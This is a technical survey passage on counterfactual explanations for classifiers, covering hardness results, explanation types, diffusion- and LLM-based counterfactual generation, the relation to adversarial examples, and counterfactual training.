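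Two shortcuts eliminate most of the search time. The first samples points around the input and examines only the pieces they fall in. On loans from Lending Club, this cut the time from 42 seconds to 0.7, but the counterfactuals were about 300 times further away on average. The second examines only pieces that contain real data points. It took 0.5 seconds, and its counterfactuals were as close on average as those from the full search on both datasets. Villani and colleagues designed it to make counterfactuals more plausible, but a piece can be large, so a counterfactual in it may still be far from any real applicant.

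PICE's standard counterfactuals lie exactly on the boundary, which makes them fragile. When Villani and colleagues sampled points very close to them, only about half received the new decision. Moving each counterfactual slightly further in the same direction raised the share to over 98%.

PICE's counterfactuals for Lending Club also changed 64 features on average, counted after categories were converted into separate yes-or-no columns. A version that searches only a few chosen features changed three, but found a counterfactual in only 87% of cases. These failures can be informative, because if an exhaustive search over income and debt finds nothing, no change to those two features alone can alter the decision. An auditor needs this kind of evidence to show that a model doesn't properly account for something relevant, and a search that can miss existing counterfactuals doesn't provide it.

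### What the hardness results mean for users

PICE's long running times reflect a general obstacle. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

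Artelt and colleagues reviewed how hard it is to compute counterfactuals. Finding the nearest counterfactual is fast for a single linear model or decision tree, but NP-hard for ReLU networks and even for an ensemble of linear models. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem NP-hard for a single linear model too, if a neural network judges plausibility.

Even finding a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one is hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs and only one hidden layer can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the optimum, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The optimum here is the lowest value of Wachter's combined objective, which includes both distance and how far the output misses the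 target. They show that an algorithm with such a guarantee could also solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem known to be NP-hard.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and computing counterfactuals may be much easier for the networks that lenders train. It also leaves open the case of continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic methods often give useful explanations and recommend aiming for reasonable counterfactuals instead of optimal ones.

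Someone using heuristic software such as DiCE can confirm the claim "With a debt of 9.9, you would have had the loan" by running the model once on that input. They can't safely claim "You would have needed to cut your debt by at least 5", because the software may have missed a smaller change. A failed search also doesn't show that no counterfactual exists.

Inferring dependence on race from the law-school counterfactuals also needs care, because a heuristic search may change race unnecessarily. The auditor can check by restoring the student's original race, keeping the other changes and running the model again. If the decision reverts, two applications that differ only in race receive different decisions, which proves that the model depends on race, however far the counterfactual is from the nearest one. If the decision stays the same, the change of race was unnecessary and doesn't show whether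 the model depends on race.

### Five types of counterfactual

Even a perfect search answers only one kind of question. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that a counterfactual method might have, work out which of them a method can have together, and derive five types of counterfactual. Their example is a model that chooses an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach in hot weather. It picks the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the weather is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

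| Type | Claim | Example | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Without this value, no input gets this decision | Unless it is hot, the choice is never the beach | No |
| Local necessary reason | Replacing this part of the input with anything else changes the decision | For a climber in mild weather, any other weather rules out the mountain | No |
| Global sufficient reason | No input with this value gets this decision | In mild weather, the choice is never the beach | Yes |
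| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, using only values that the present input lacks | For a climber in mild weather, a preference for reading would always rule out the mountain | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | With this value and the rest of the input unchanged, the decision changes | For a reader in freezing weather, a preference for skiing would change the cinema to the mountain | Yes |

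Amgoud and Cooper prove that methods which pick the closest input with a different decision, including Wachter's method and DiCE, all produce credulous sufficient reasons, whatever distance they use. Such a reason holds only for the input in question. Skiing changes the decision for the reader in freezing weather, but a skier in mild weather still gets the cinema. A debt of 9.9 is enough for the applicant with an income of 30, but someone with the same debt and an income of 20 scores −0.98 and is refused. The explanation therefore doesn't imply that every applicant with a debt under 10 gets the loan.

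No change to the software would remove this limit entirely. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet three conditions at once: it always gives an answer, it uses only new values, and those values change the decision for every input that contains them. They suggest, without an experiment of their own, that people may prefer necessary reasons, which are short because they omit replacement values. But necessary reasons are often unavailable for numerical features. The refused loan applicant has none, because a lower income and a higher debt would also lead to a refusal.

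The types also differ in how hard they are to verify. If the model is a logical formula with yes-or-no features, confirming a credulous sufficient reason takes one run of the model. Confirming that a counterfactual is the nearest, or that a global reason holds, is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution, because one exception among the possible inputs would refute the claim.

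## Computing counterfactuals for images and text

The searches that work on a lender's file fail on photographs and sentences. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the smallest change that flips a decision is usually an adversarial example, which adjusts many of those numbers by amounts too slight to see. Limiting the number of changed pixels doesn't help. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) point out in *ECINN* that changing a single pixel can be enough to alter a prediction, but such a change is useless as an explanation.

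Text poses a different problem because words can't be changed gradually. Software can raise an income by a pound at a time and track how the score changes, but to get from "good" to "bad" it has to replace one whole word with another.

Most methods for images search only among pictures that a generative model can produce. They encode the image as a list of numbers (its code), change the code until the classifier changes its decision, and decode the result. A good decoder produces only realistic pictures, so changing the code tends to alter something visible, such as the mouth or hair colour.

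### Exact edits in an invertible network

An invertible network is one that can run backwards, so it can recover the exact image from the features it computed. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, trained one to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal, which it did correctly for 96.7% of test images. The network turns an image x into features z = φ(x), and a linear final layer computes the score:

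s = wᵀz + b

Here wᵀz means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Adding α times the weights to the features gives a new score:

wᵀ(z + αw) + b = s + α·wᵀw

Since wᵀw is the sum of the squared weights, we can calculate how much a step will change the score before taking it. The inverse network then produces the counterfactual image, φ⁻¹(z + αw).

Suppose there are only two features, with z = (1, 2), w = (1, −2) and b = 0. The score is 1 − 4 = −3, and wᵀw is 5. An α of 0.6 moves the features to (1.6, 0.8) and the score to exactly 0, which is a flip point. An α of 0.7 gives (1.7, 0.6) and a score of 0.5, so the decision changes. Moving along w is the shortest route to the boundary, as it was for the loan applicant, but the distance here is between features, so the same step could be large or small in pixels.

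ECINN applies the idea to an invertible classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average code. It adds a multiple of the difference between the two classes' average codes to the image's code. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend showing two results: a "tipping-point" counterfactual on the boundary and a "convincing" one that the classifier assigns to the new class with high confidence. For an image whose code is the average for its class, the multiples are about 0.5 and 1.05, so the convincing image's code is close to the other class's average. The tipping-point image differs less from the original but can be hard to interpret, because ears halfway between a cat's and a dog's, for example, may look like neither.

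Each counterfactual takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas one earlier method allowed a thousand runs of the classifier by default. But the classifier has to be invertible, and few are. Hvilshøj and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a trade-off between how well such a network classifies and how good its images look.

A single direction also mixes all the features that separate the classes. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a blond-hair classifier in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Moving an image straight across the classifier's decision boundary can change hair colour, makeup and apparent gender at once, so the viewer can't tell which of these affected the classification.

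### Steering a diffusion model

Ordinary classifiers can't generate images, so counterfactual images have to come from a separate generative model. Since about 2022 this has usually been a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It can create a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, software adds only some noise to the original image, so that the layout survives, and uses the classifier's gradient to steer the image as the diffusion model removes the noise.

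Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, do this as follows:

1. Add noise to the original image, up to step 60 on a scale of 200.
2. Estimate what the clean image would look like.
3. Run the classifier on that estimate. Compute a gradient that favours the target class and penalises differences from the original.
4. Remove a little noise and shift the result in the direction given by the gradient.
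5. Keep the new pixels only where the classifier's gradient is strongest, and restore the original elsewhere. For smiles, the starting region is the top 5% of pixels.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The estimate in step 2 comes from reversing the formula for adding noise. Suppose the noisy value of a pixel is 0.8 times its original value plus 0.6 times random noise. A pixel of 0.5 with noise of −1 becomes −0.2. If the diffusion model guesses that the noise was −0.9, the clean estimate is (−0.2 + 0.54) ÷ 0.8 = 0.425, which is fairly close to 0.5. The classifier judges this clean estimate, so it never has to judge a noisy image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for classifiers that can read noisy images as a major weakness of diffusion methods.

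According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to steer a diffusion model in this way. DiME ran a whole denoising sequence at every step to get a clean image, so its running time grew with the square of the number of steps. Guo and colleagues report that MaskDiME is more than 30 times faster because it estimates the clean image in a single step.

Several other methods modify this approach. ACE (unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name) starts with an adversarial search and uses the diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. RCSB, from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), allows changes only inside a chosen region. LDCE and ECED save time by editing a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. ECED, which Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with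 Latent Diffusion*, first uses an attribution method to find the region to edit.

The newest of these methods is Zeng, Guo and colleagues' *CLEAR* (2026), which is unrelated to White and d'Avila Garcez's CLEAR. It also edits a compressed code, starting from a mixture of 60% original and 40% noise. Its generative model uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that directly predicts which way to move from noise towards an image. At each of 20 steps, this model pulls the code towards a natural picture while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the target class. When the two pulls conflict, CLEAR removes some or all of the part of the classifier's pull that directly opposes the generative model's. It removes 40% of that part if the cosine of the angle between the two pulls is −0.2, and all of it if the cosine is −0.5 or below.

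### Validity and realism of recent methods

For images, researchers measure validity by the flip rate, the share of images for which the classifier's decision changes. They usually measure realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. Zeng and colleagues report these figures for adding or removing a smile in photographs of celebrities, and for switching between zebras and sorrel horses:

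| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: FID | Horse–zebra: flip rate | Horse–zebra: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 0% | 222.9 |
| ACE (version that favours few changed pixels) | 95.0% | 3.2 | 47.0% | 84.5 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.0 | 94.7% | 8.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.5 | 99.7% | 32.5 |
| LDCE (text-guided version) | not given | 13.6 | 81.0% | 82.4 |
| ECED (better-scoring version) | not given | 7.6 | 98.0% | 33.0 |
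| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.2 | 99.9% | 24.3 |

By these measures, generating counterfactuals for smiles is nearly a solved problem. The methods differ far more at turning a horse into a zebra, which requires changing much of the image. RCSB produces the most realistic results, and CLEAR flips the classifier's prediction most reliably. CLEAR is also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

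The FID scores exaggerate the progress on smiles. CLEAR restores the original pixels outside the edited region, so its images get good FID scores partly because they are mostly untouched photographs. A variant of FID reduces this bias by comparing the counterfactuals with photographs other than the ones edited. On that variant, DiME scores 27.7 and CLEAR 17.4, a ratio of 1.6, compared with more than eight on standard FID.

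Bender and colleagues' DiDAE computes counterfactuals without gradients. It takes the code that a large pretrained vision model computes for an image and changes one component, such as hair colour, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. A diffusion model then generates an image from the edited code. On a synthetic dataset of grey squares, DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals a second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, the strongest gradient-based method. But retraining the classifier on SCE's counterfactuals removed 91% of its errors, compared with 77% for DiDAE's.

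### Separating the classifier from the generative model

A high flip rate and a low FID show that the classifier assigns realistic pictures to the other class, but not that the visible changes are the reason. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another. A counterfactual may reflect the classifier's boundary, the generative model's bias toward typical pictures, or an artifact of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern about realistic counterfactuals that don't match how the classifier decides.

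The confusion can mislead an auditor in two ways. If most of the smiling people in a generative model's training data wear lipstick, the model may add lipstick whenever it adds a smile, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on lipstick. If the classifier instead relies on a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner, a generative model that never learned to draw the mark will produce some other change, and the auditor will miss the fault.

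In experiments with CLEAR, Zeng and colleagues found that the classifier and the generative model conflicted frequently in every task, and more often towards the end of the process. CLEAR keeps between 83% and 89% of the part of the classifier's pull that opposes the generative model. For smiles, keeping all of it doubled the FID to 4.5, and removing all of it cut the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. The finished picture is a compromise between what the classifier responds to and what is likely under the generative model, and a viewer can't tell from the picture how far it favours either one.

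*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests whether counterfactuals expose a fault that the researchers planted in a classifier. They added a copyright-style tag to the corner of face photographs so that it correlated with smiling, then trained the classifier on these images. DiME flipped the classifier's decision for 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to a second network trained to imitate the classifier. Retraining on DiME's counterfactuals removed just 3% of the classifier's errors on photographs where the tag no longer correlated with smiling.

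SCE, the method proposed in the same paper, did much better. Its flip rate was 94%, all of its flips carried over, and retraining removed about 70% of the errors. It searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier to avoid local quirks, then checks the result on the real one. However, the comparison comes from SCE's inventors. An edit can also carry over to an imitation without meaning anything to a person. Bender and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SCE, warn about this and give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. DiME's low figures still show that a method can have a high flip rate and produce poor explanations.

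If an edit changes pixels only inside one region and the decision flips, something in that region caused the flip. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* calls the lack of such a restriction a fundamental flaw in earlier methods. In its example, a classifier correctly labels a bird as a jay, and edits to two different regions give two explanations of what would change the label to bulbul. However, the generative model still determines what appears inside each region.

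DiDAE changes one component at a time, then checks whether the real classifier changes its decision and whether the intended component actually changed in the finished image. Applied to a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, it found 40 images where altering a view down receding tracks flipped the decision. These checks don't rule out other changes in the image. To investigate those, an auditor could use the test suggested earlier for the law-school network, undoing one visible change at a time and running the classifier again.

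A method can also leave the classifier out entirely. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) compares medical images of healthy people and patients to learn which features are common to both groups and which are specific to one, then swaps only the specific ones. The paper presents independence from the classifier's biases as an advantage. This independence may help in studying a disease, but it makes the resulting images unsuitable for finding those biases.

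### Medical counterfactuals without a generative model

Kelly and colleagues address their own objection by dropping the generative model. To explain why a classifier labeled a brain scan healthy, they take pixel values from scans that the same classifier labeled diseased.

The preparation uses a tool called ReX, which divides each diseased scan into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them and runs the classifier on every version. It then subdivides the parts that keep the "diseased" result and repeats the process from different starting divisions. ReX uses the results to rank pixels by how responsible they are for the classification. It then uses the ranking to extract a small set of pixels that is enough for a "diseased" result when everything else is blank. A stricter version, called a complete explanation, also requires that blanking out those pixels in the original scan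 would change the result.

For a scan that the classifier calls healthy, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the most similar diseased scan and look up its explanation.
2. List the pixel values in that explanation.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the spot where the abnormality was in the diseased one. A clinician can choose another spot.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
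5. Keep going until the classification changes or the image has moved too far from the original. In the latter case, try a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the edges of the successful patch.

The algorithm is deterministic, and every altered value comes from a scan that the classifier has already labeled diseased. If no rectangle works, the algorithm returns nothing.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all classified as negative. With complete explanations, the method changed the result for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images within modest distances of the originals (the limits for the skin images were looser). At those distances it beat both a diffusion method and one based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. The diffusion method sometimes returned an image that seemed to come from a different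 patient. The GAN's counterfactuals were nearly all alike, which suggests that it had learned one transformation and applied it to every image. On the skin images, both generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed.

The algorithm transfers pixel values without the arrangement that made them look like a tumour, so the result can be unrealistic, a slightly altered patch with no medical meaning. Kelly and colleagues accept this because an audit is meant to test whether a meaningless patch can produce a diagnosis. A clinician who sees such a patch learns that the classifier is fragile at that spot, but may not learn which features it normally uses.

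Outside factors still influence explanations made without a generative model. ReX's explanations depend on how the classifier responds to mostly blank scans, which it would never be given in a hospital. The results also depend on how varied the reference scans are. The evaluation favored small changes, which this method was built to make. It didn't include a classifier with a known fault, so it can't show whether the patches point to what the classifier relies on. Clinicians haven't tried the images yet.

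### Replacing words

The simplest way to build a counterfactual for text is to replace words and rerun the classifier, but the number of possible versions grows quickly. A 20-word sentence with 50 candidate replacements for each word has 1,000 versions with one word changed, 475,000 with two and over 142 million with three. A greedy search avoids testing most of these by keeping the single replacement that moves the score furthest, then repeating. It can miss pairs of words that matter only together, and replacing words independently tends to produce bad grammar.

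Attribution can narrow the search. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes CGG, a method that selects the 25% of words with the highest attributions and prompts a language model to change them. Another method, FIZLE, just prompts a language model for a minimal edit that would change the label. In both methods, the language model makes only one attempt, and the edit often fails to change the classifier's decision.

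### Rewriting with feedback

Wang and colleagues' own method, iFlip, lets the language model revise its failed attempts. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, and the target label is negative. The language model might first change "superb" to "decent". If the classifier still labels the review positive, the language model receives its failed attempt with feedback, and might next write "The plot is thin and the acting is wooden". If the classifier labels this version negative, iFlip stops.

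The feedback is the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words with the highest attributions, or the language model's written criticism of its own attempt. Stopping at the first success mattered because later rewrites sometimes undid a valid counterfactual.

The table gives the share of decisions that changed when Llama 3.3 70B edited the text and BERT, a smaller language model, classified it. The figures in brackets measure similarity to the original text, with a maximum of 1. The Causal What-Ifs method also revises its edits repeatedly, but without outside feedback. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

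| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.7% (0.87) | 52.6% (0.69) | 30.7% (0.85) | 27.1% (0.94) |
| FIZLE | 92.4% (0.87) | 41.6% (0.71) | 40.2% (0.90) | 53.4% (0.93) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% (0.79) | 63.6% (0.46) | 37.2% (0.82) | 42.0% (0.90) |
| iFlip with written criticism | 99.6% (0.90) | 90.0% (0.53) | 56.6% (0.82) | 68.0% (0.86) |

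iFlip changes the decision more often on every task. On news topics it does so partly by rewriting heavily, and a similarity of 0.53 leaves the reader with little idea of which words mattered. Three people who rated counterfactuals for ten news articles also preferred iFlip, giving it an average of 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE and 2.7 for CGG. That is too small a group to establish much.

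Most of the improvement seems to come from checking and retrying, and little from the content of the feedback. With a smaller language model, OLMo 2 7B, the best of the three rival methods changed 51% of the news classifier's decisions, while iFlip without feedback changed 74%. Feedback naming the most important words raised this to 80%, but naming random words raised it almost as much, to 79%. Wang and colleagues observe that language models often rephrase whole sentences even when told which words to change.

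Text counterfactuals can therefore also confuse the classifier with the generative model. A language model asked to make a review negative will rewrite it using what it has learned about negative reviews, and any competent classifier should change its decision. Such an edit is valid but tells an auditor almost nothing. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheist posts. A language model asked to turn one of those posts into a Christian one would probably rewrite the argument and leave "Posting" in place. If the classifier's decision then stayed the same, iFlip would record a failure, but an auditor would learn more from that failure than from most of iFlip's successes.

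## When the smallest change is meaningless to a person

Most image methods use a generative model to avoid returning adversarial examples, but an adversarial example is also evidence about the classifier.

### How invisible changes add up

Suppose that a linear classifier sorts handwritten digits into 3s (a score below 0) and 9s (a score above 0). The images have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Now raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so the total shift is

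10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, each pixel has changed by about two and a half levels, which is hardly visible. Yet an image of a 3 that scored −0.9 now scores 0.1, and the classifier labels it a 9.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. This change works because every pixel moves in the direction of its weight. A search for the nearest counterfactual finds the same pattern, since the shortest path to a straight boundary follows the weight vector.

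A single pixel can shift the score by at most 0.01, so a sparser change would have to turn 100 pixels from black to white or the reverse. Its straight-line distance is ten times that of the invisible change (10 compared with 1), but if distance is the sum of all the changes, the two are equally far (100 each). The viewer sees either nothing or scattered specks, neither of which has anything to do with handwriting.

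The effect grows with the number of features, which is why the two-feature loan model doesn't show it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this mechanism to explain why neural networks, which behave much like linear models, are easy to fool. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that other researchers dispute this explanation. Tanay and Griffin, for example, argue that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

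### The same search under two names

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared algorithms for explaining models with algorithms for attacking them. One of the attacks, DeepFool, repeatedly steps towards the boundary as if the model were linear. If w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, each step is

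change = −(score ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

The first loan model gives the refused applicant a score of −1. Its weights are 0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt, so ‖w‖² is 0.05. DeepFool therefore raises income by 2 and cuts debt by 4. This takes the applicant to an income of 32 and a debt of 11, the same closest flip point as before.

Wachter's search gives almost the same answer if it uses squared straight-line distance and a target of 0:

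change = −(score ÷ (1/λ + ‖w‖²)) × w

With λ at 100, income rises by 1.67 and debt falls by 3.33. With λ at 10,000, the changes are 1.996 and 3.992. Pawelczyk and colleagues claim that one finite setting makes the match exact, but their derivation omits a factor. With the factor restored, the two answers match only in the limit as λ grows. A third algorithm, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, also moves a linear model's input along the weights, so it can be set to give the same result.

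Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on the distance between the explanation and the attack for models that are only roughly linear near the input. They found no violations on three datasets covering income, bail and credit, but this is weak evidence because the limits can be very loose. For the loan applicant with λ at 1,000, the two solutions are 0.09 apart, while the limit is about 219.

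Their direct comparisons are more informative. The table shows how closely pairs of methods, applied to small neural networks, agreed on the order of the feature changes from largest increase to largest decrease. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and NAE, an attack, both search the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and reconstructs them.

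| Counterfactual method | Attack | Bail data | Income data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's | Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter's | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter's | NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini and Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The near-perfect match between C-CHVAE and NAE is largely due to the set-up. Both used the same autoencoder, and C-CHVAE could change every feature, so their objectives were identical. The match between Wachter's method and the first two attacks is more informative because the algorithms differ. However, all the real datasets were tabular, and nobody judged whether the altered records deserved their new decisions. The study shows that the same calculation can produce both explanations and attacks, but it doesn't settle whether the results are the same kind of thing.

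### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought it differed from other counterfactuals because attacks spread small changes over many features and the altered images don't come from a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. An attack can change a single pixel and still explain nothing. Altered images also exist in the world, since people have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs.

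Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changed features mean to people. A change to income makes sense to a borrower, while a change to the redness of one pixel doesn't. They would like to express image counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units. For instance, a photograph labelled "building" might have been labelled "car" if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But many units don't match any one concept. Researchers found one that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

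Freiesleben instead distinguishes the two by correctness: only adversarial examples must be misclassified. In his example, a classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples but would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a particular 3.

His other criterion is that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, because a more distant one may include unnecessary changes. An attacker only needs an input that is close enough, and may prefer a more distant one because it is more likely to fool other models too.

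An image and a loan application show where the two accounts differ. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who is refused, then approved after claiming to have two more pets than she does.

| Changed input | Is it misclassified? (Freiesleben) | Does the change mean something? (Browne and Swift) |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 with invisible changes, now labelled 9 | Yes, so it is adversarial | No, so it explains nothing |
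| A 3 with its upper loop closed, now labelled 9 | No, so it isn't adversarial | Yes, so it can explain |
| A refused application with two more pets, now approved | Only if she would fail to repay | Yes, so it can explain |

They agree about the digits, but the example is awkward for Freiesleben's closeness criterion. The invisible change is the closest by pixel distance, so it counts as the counterfactual and the closed loop doesn't. He could reply that pixel distance is the wrong measure, and he does suspect that poorly justified distances are part of the problem.

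The loan case is harder for him. Whether changing the number of pets produces an adversarial example depends on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, which the lender can't observe if it refuses her. Browne and Swift go further and argue that decisions like these have no independent correct answer, because the prediction determines the outcome. But their criterion doesn't help an auditor much either, because "With two more pets, you would have had the loan" is meaningful and still describes a faulty model.

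An auditor can check whether the model behaves intuitively without deciding what to call these inputs. A competent person would expect the decision to stay the same after the invisible change and after the extra pets, but it changed in both cases.

### What an auditor can learn from an invisible counterfactual

A counterfactual fails as an explanation for a user who can't see what changed. It still shows an auditor that the classifier behaves unintuitively at that image. But such counterfactuals are common in conventionally trained image networks, so finding one doesn't single out a bad classifier. The size of the change needed is more informative, and researchers have measured it for many networks.

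The finding's implications for ordinary photographs depend on why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben describes several competing explanations. According to Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples lie mainly in regions that real data rarely reaches. If so, they may reveal little about how the classifier handles normal images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people don't use. If that is right, an invisible counterfactual contains patterns the classifier relies on all the time.

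Plausibility constraints can hide the finding altogether. Suppose a generative model trained on handwriting can only draw pen strokes. To turn the 3 into a 9, it closes the upper loop, changing 200 pixels by 0.5 each. If every change has the right sign, the score rises by 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 and the label flips. An auditor who saw only this picture might conclude that the classifier recognizes digits the way people do. The picture is a valid counterfactual, but it is about seven times as far from the original as the counterfactual with invisible changes.

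In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) warn that software can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. An auditor can check for this by searching with and without the plausibility constraint and comparing how far each result is from the original input. A large gap means that the plausible counterfactual makes the classifier look better than it is.

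### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

Instead of constraining the search, we can change the model. Adversarial training slightly alters training examples in whatever way most harms the classifier, and trains it to keep the original labels. For a linear classifier, changing every pixel by a small amount ε can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the digit example, this limit is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A classifier with 100 weights of ±0.1 and the rest at 0 has the same ‖w‖², but the absolute values of its weights add up to 10, so the same change shifts its score by at most 0.1. Adversarial training pushes a linear model towards weights like these, which depend on fewer, stronger cues.

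Counterfactual training, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, also uses finished counterfactuals. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick some training examples, choose a different target class for each, and find a real example of that class.
2. Search for a counterfactual by gradient descent.
3. Save an early version from the search, before any feature has moved by more than a small limit. Train the network to give this version its original label.
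4. Take the finished counterfactual and compare it with the real example. Adjust the network to lower the counterfactual's score for the target class and raise the real example's score.
5. Train on the ordinary examples as usual.

Step 4 discourages implausible counterfactuals. In the first loan model, an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of −2.5 is on the boundary, although no such person exists. Counterfactual training would lower this applicant's score and raise the score of a real customer who repaid. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two adjustments increasingly cancel out.

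Users can also protect a feature such as age. Step 4 then treats the real example as having the same age as the counterfactual, so this step does not train the network to rely on age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature, under assumptions about how the data are distributed.

They compared counterfactual training with conventional training on nine datasets, six of which appear below. Implausibility is the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class. Cost is the distance from the original input when the search can't change the protected features.

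| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Validity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data (concentric circles) | −59% | −43% | 51%, 100% |
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99%, 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | −11% | −66% | 100%, 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100%, 100% |

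The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, is for the artificial circles dataset, using a second measure that compares whole distributions. On that measure, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% for the four real tabular datasets, and the result for digits was too noisy to interpret.

Some of the drawbacks arise because the training works. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that the conventionally trained digit network had adversarial counterfactuals that needed only small changes to the image, so removing them leaves more distant ones. The drop in validity has a similar cause, and longer searches can partly reverse it. But training also takes longer, and the results depend heavily on the settings and on the method used to generate counterfactuals.

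The clearest gain was in robustness. Under attacks that changed each feature by up to 0.1, the accuracy of some conventionally trained networks fell almost to zero, while the counterfactually trained ones remained fairly accurate. Accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially only for Give Me Some Credit. Using only the adversarial part (step 3) also made networks more robust and usually made counterfactuals more plausible, though less consistently. The networks were small, by default with one hidden layer of 32 units, so the results may not carry over to large image classifiers.

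### Counterfactuals that fail after retraining

A counterfactual just past the boundary is fragile even if its meaning is clear. With a debt of 9.9, the loan applicant scores 0.02 and gets the loan. If retraining changed the model's constant from −1 to −1.05, the same application would score −0.03 and the lender would refuse it. With a debt of 9, the applicant would still get the loan after retraining, with a score of 0.15.

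Black and colleagues measured how often this happens in neural networks. For each of six datasets, they computed counterfactuals for one network and tested them on 100 others that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that no longer received the desired decision, and the effect of Stable Neighbor Search, the remedy they propose.

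| Dataset | Nearest counterfactual | Autoencoder method | Nearest, then Stable Neighbor Search | Distance before and after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 35% | 6% | 4.49, 6.23 |
| Seizures | 77% | 11% | 13% | 8.23, 9.60 |
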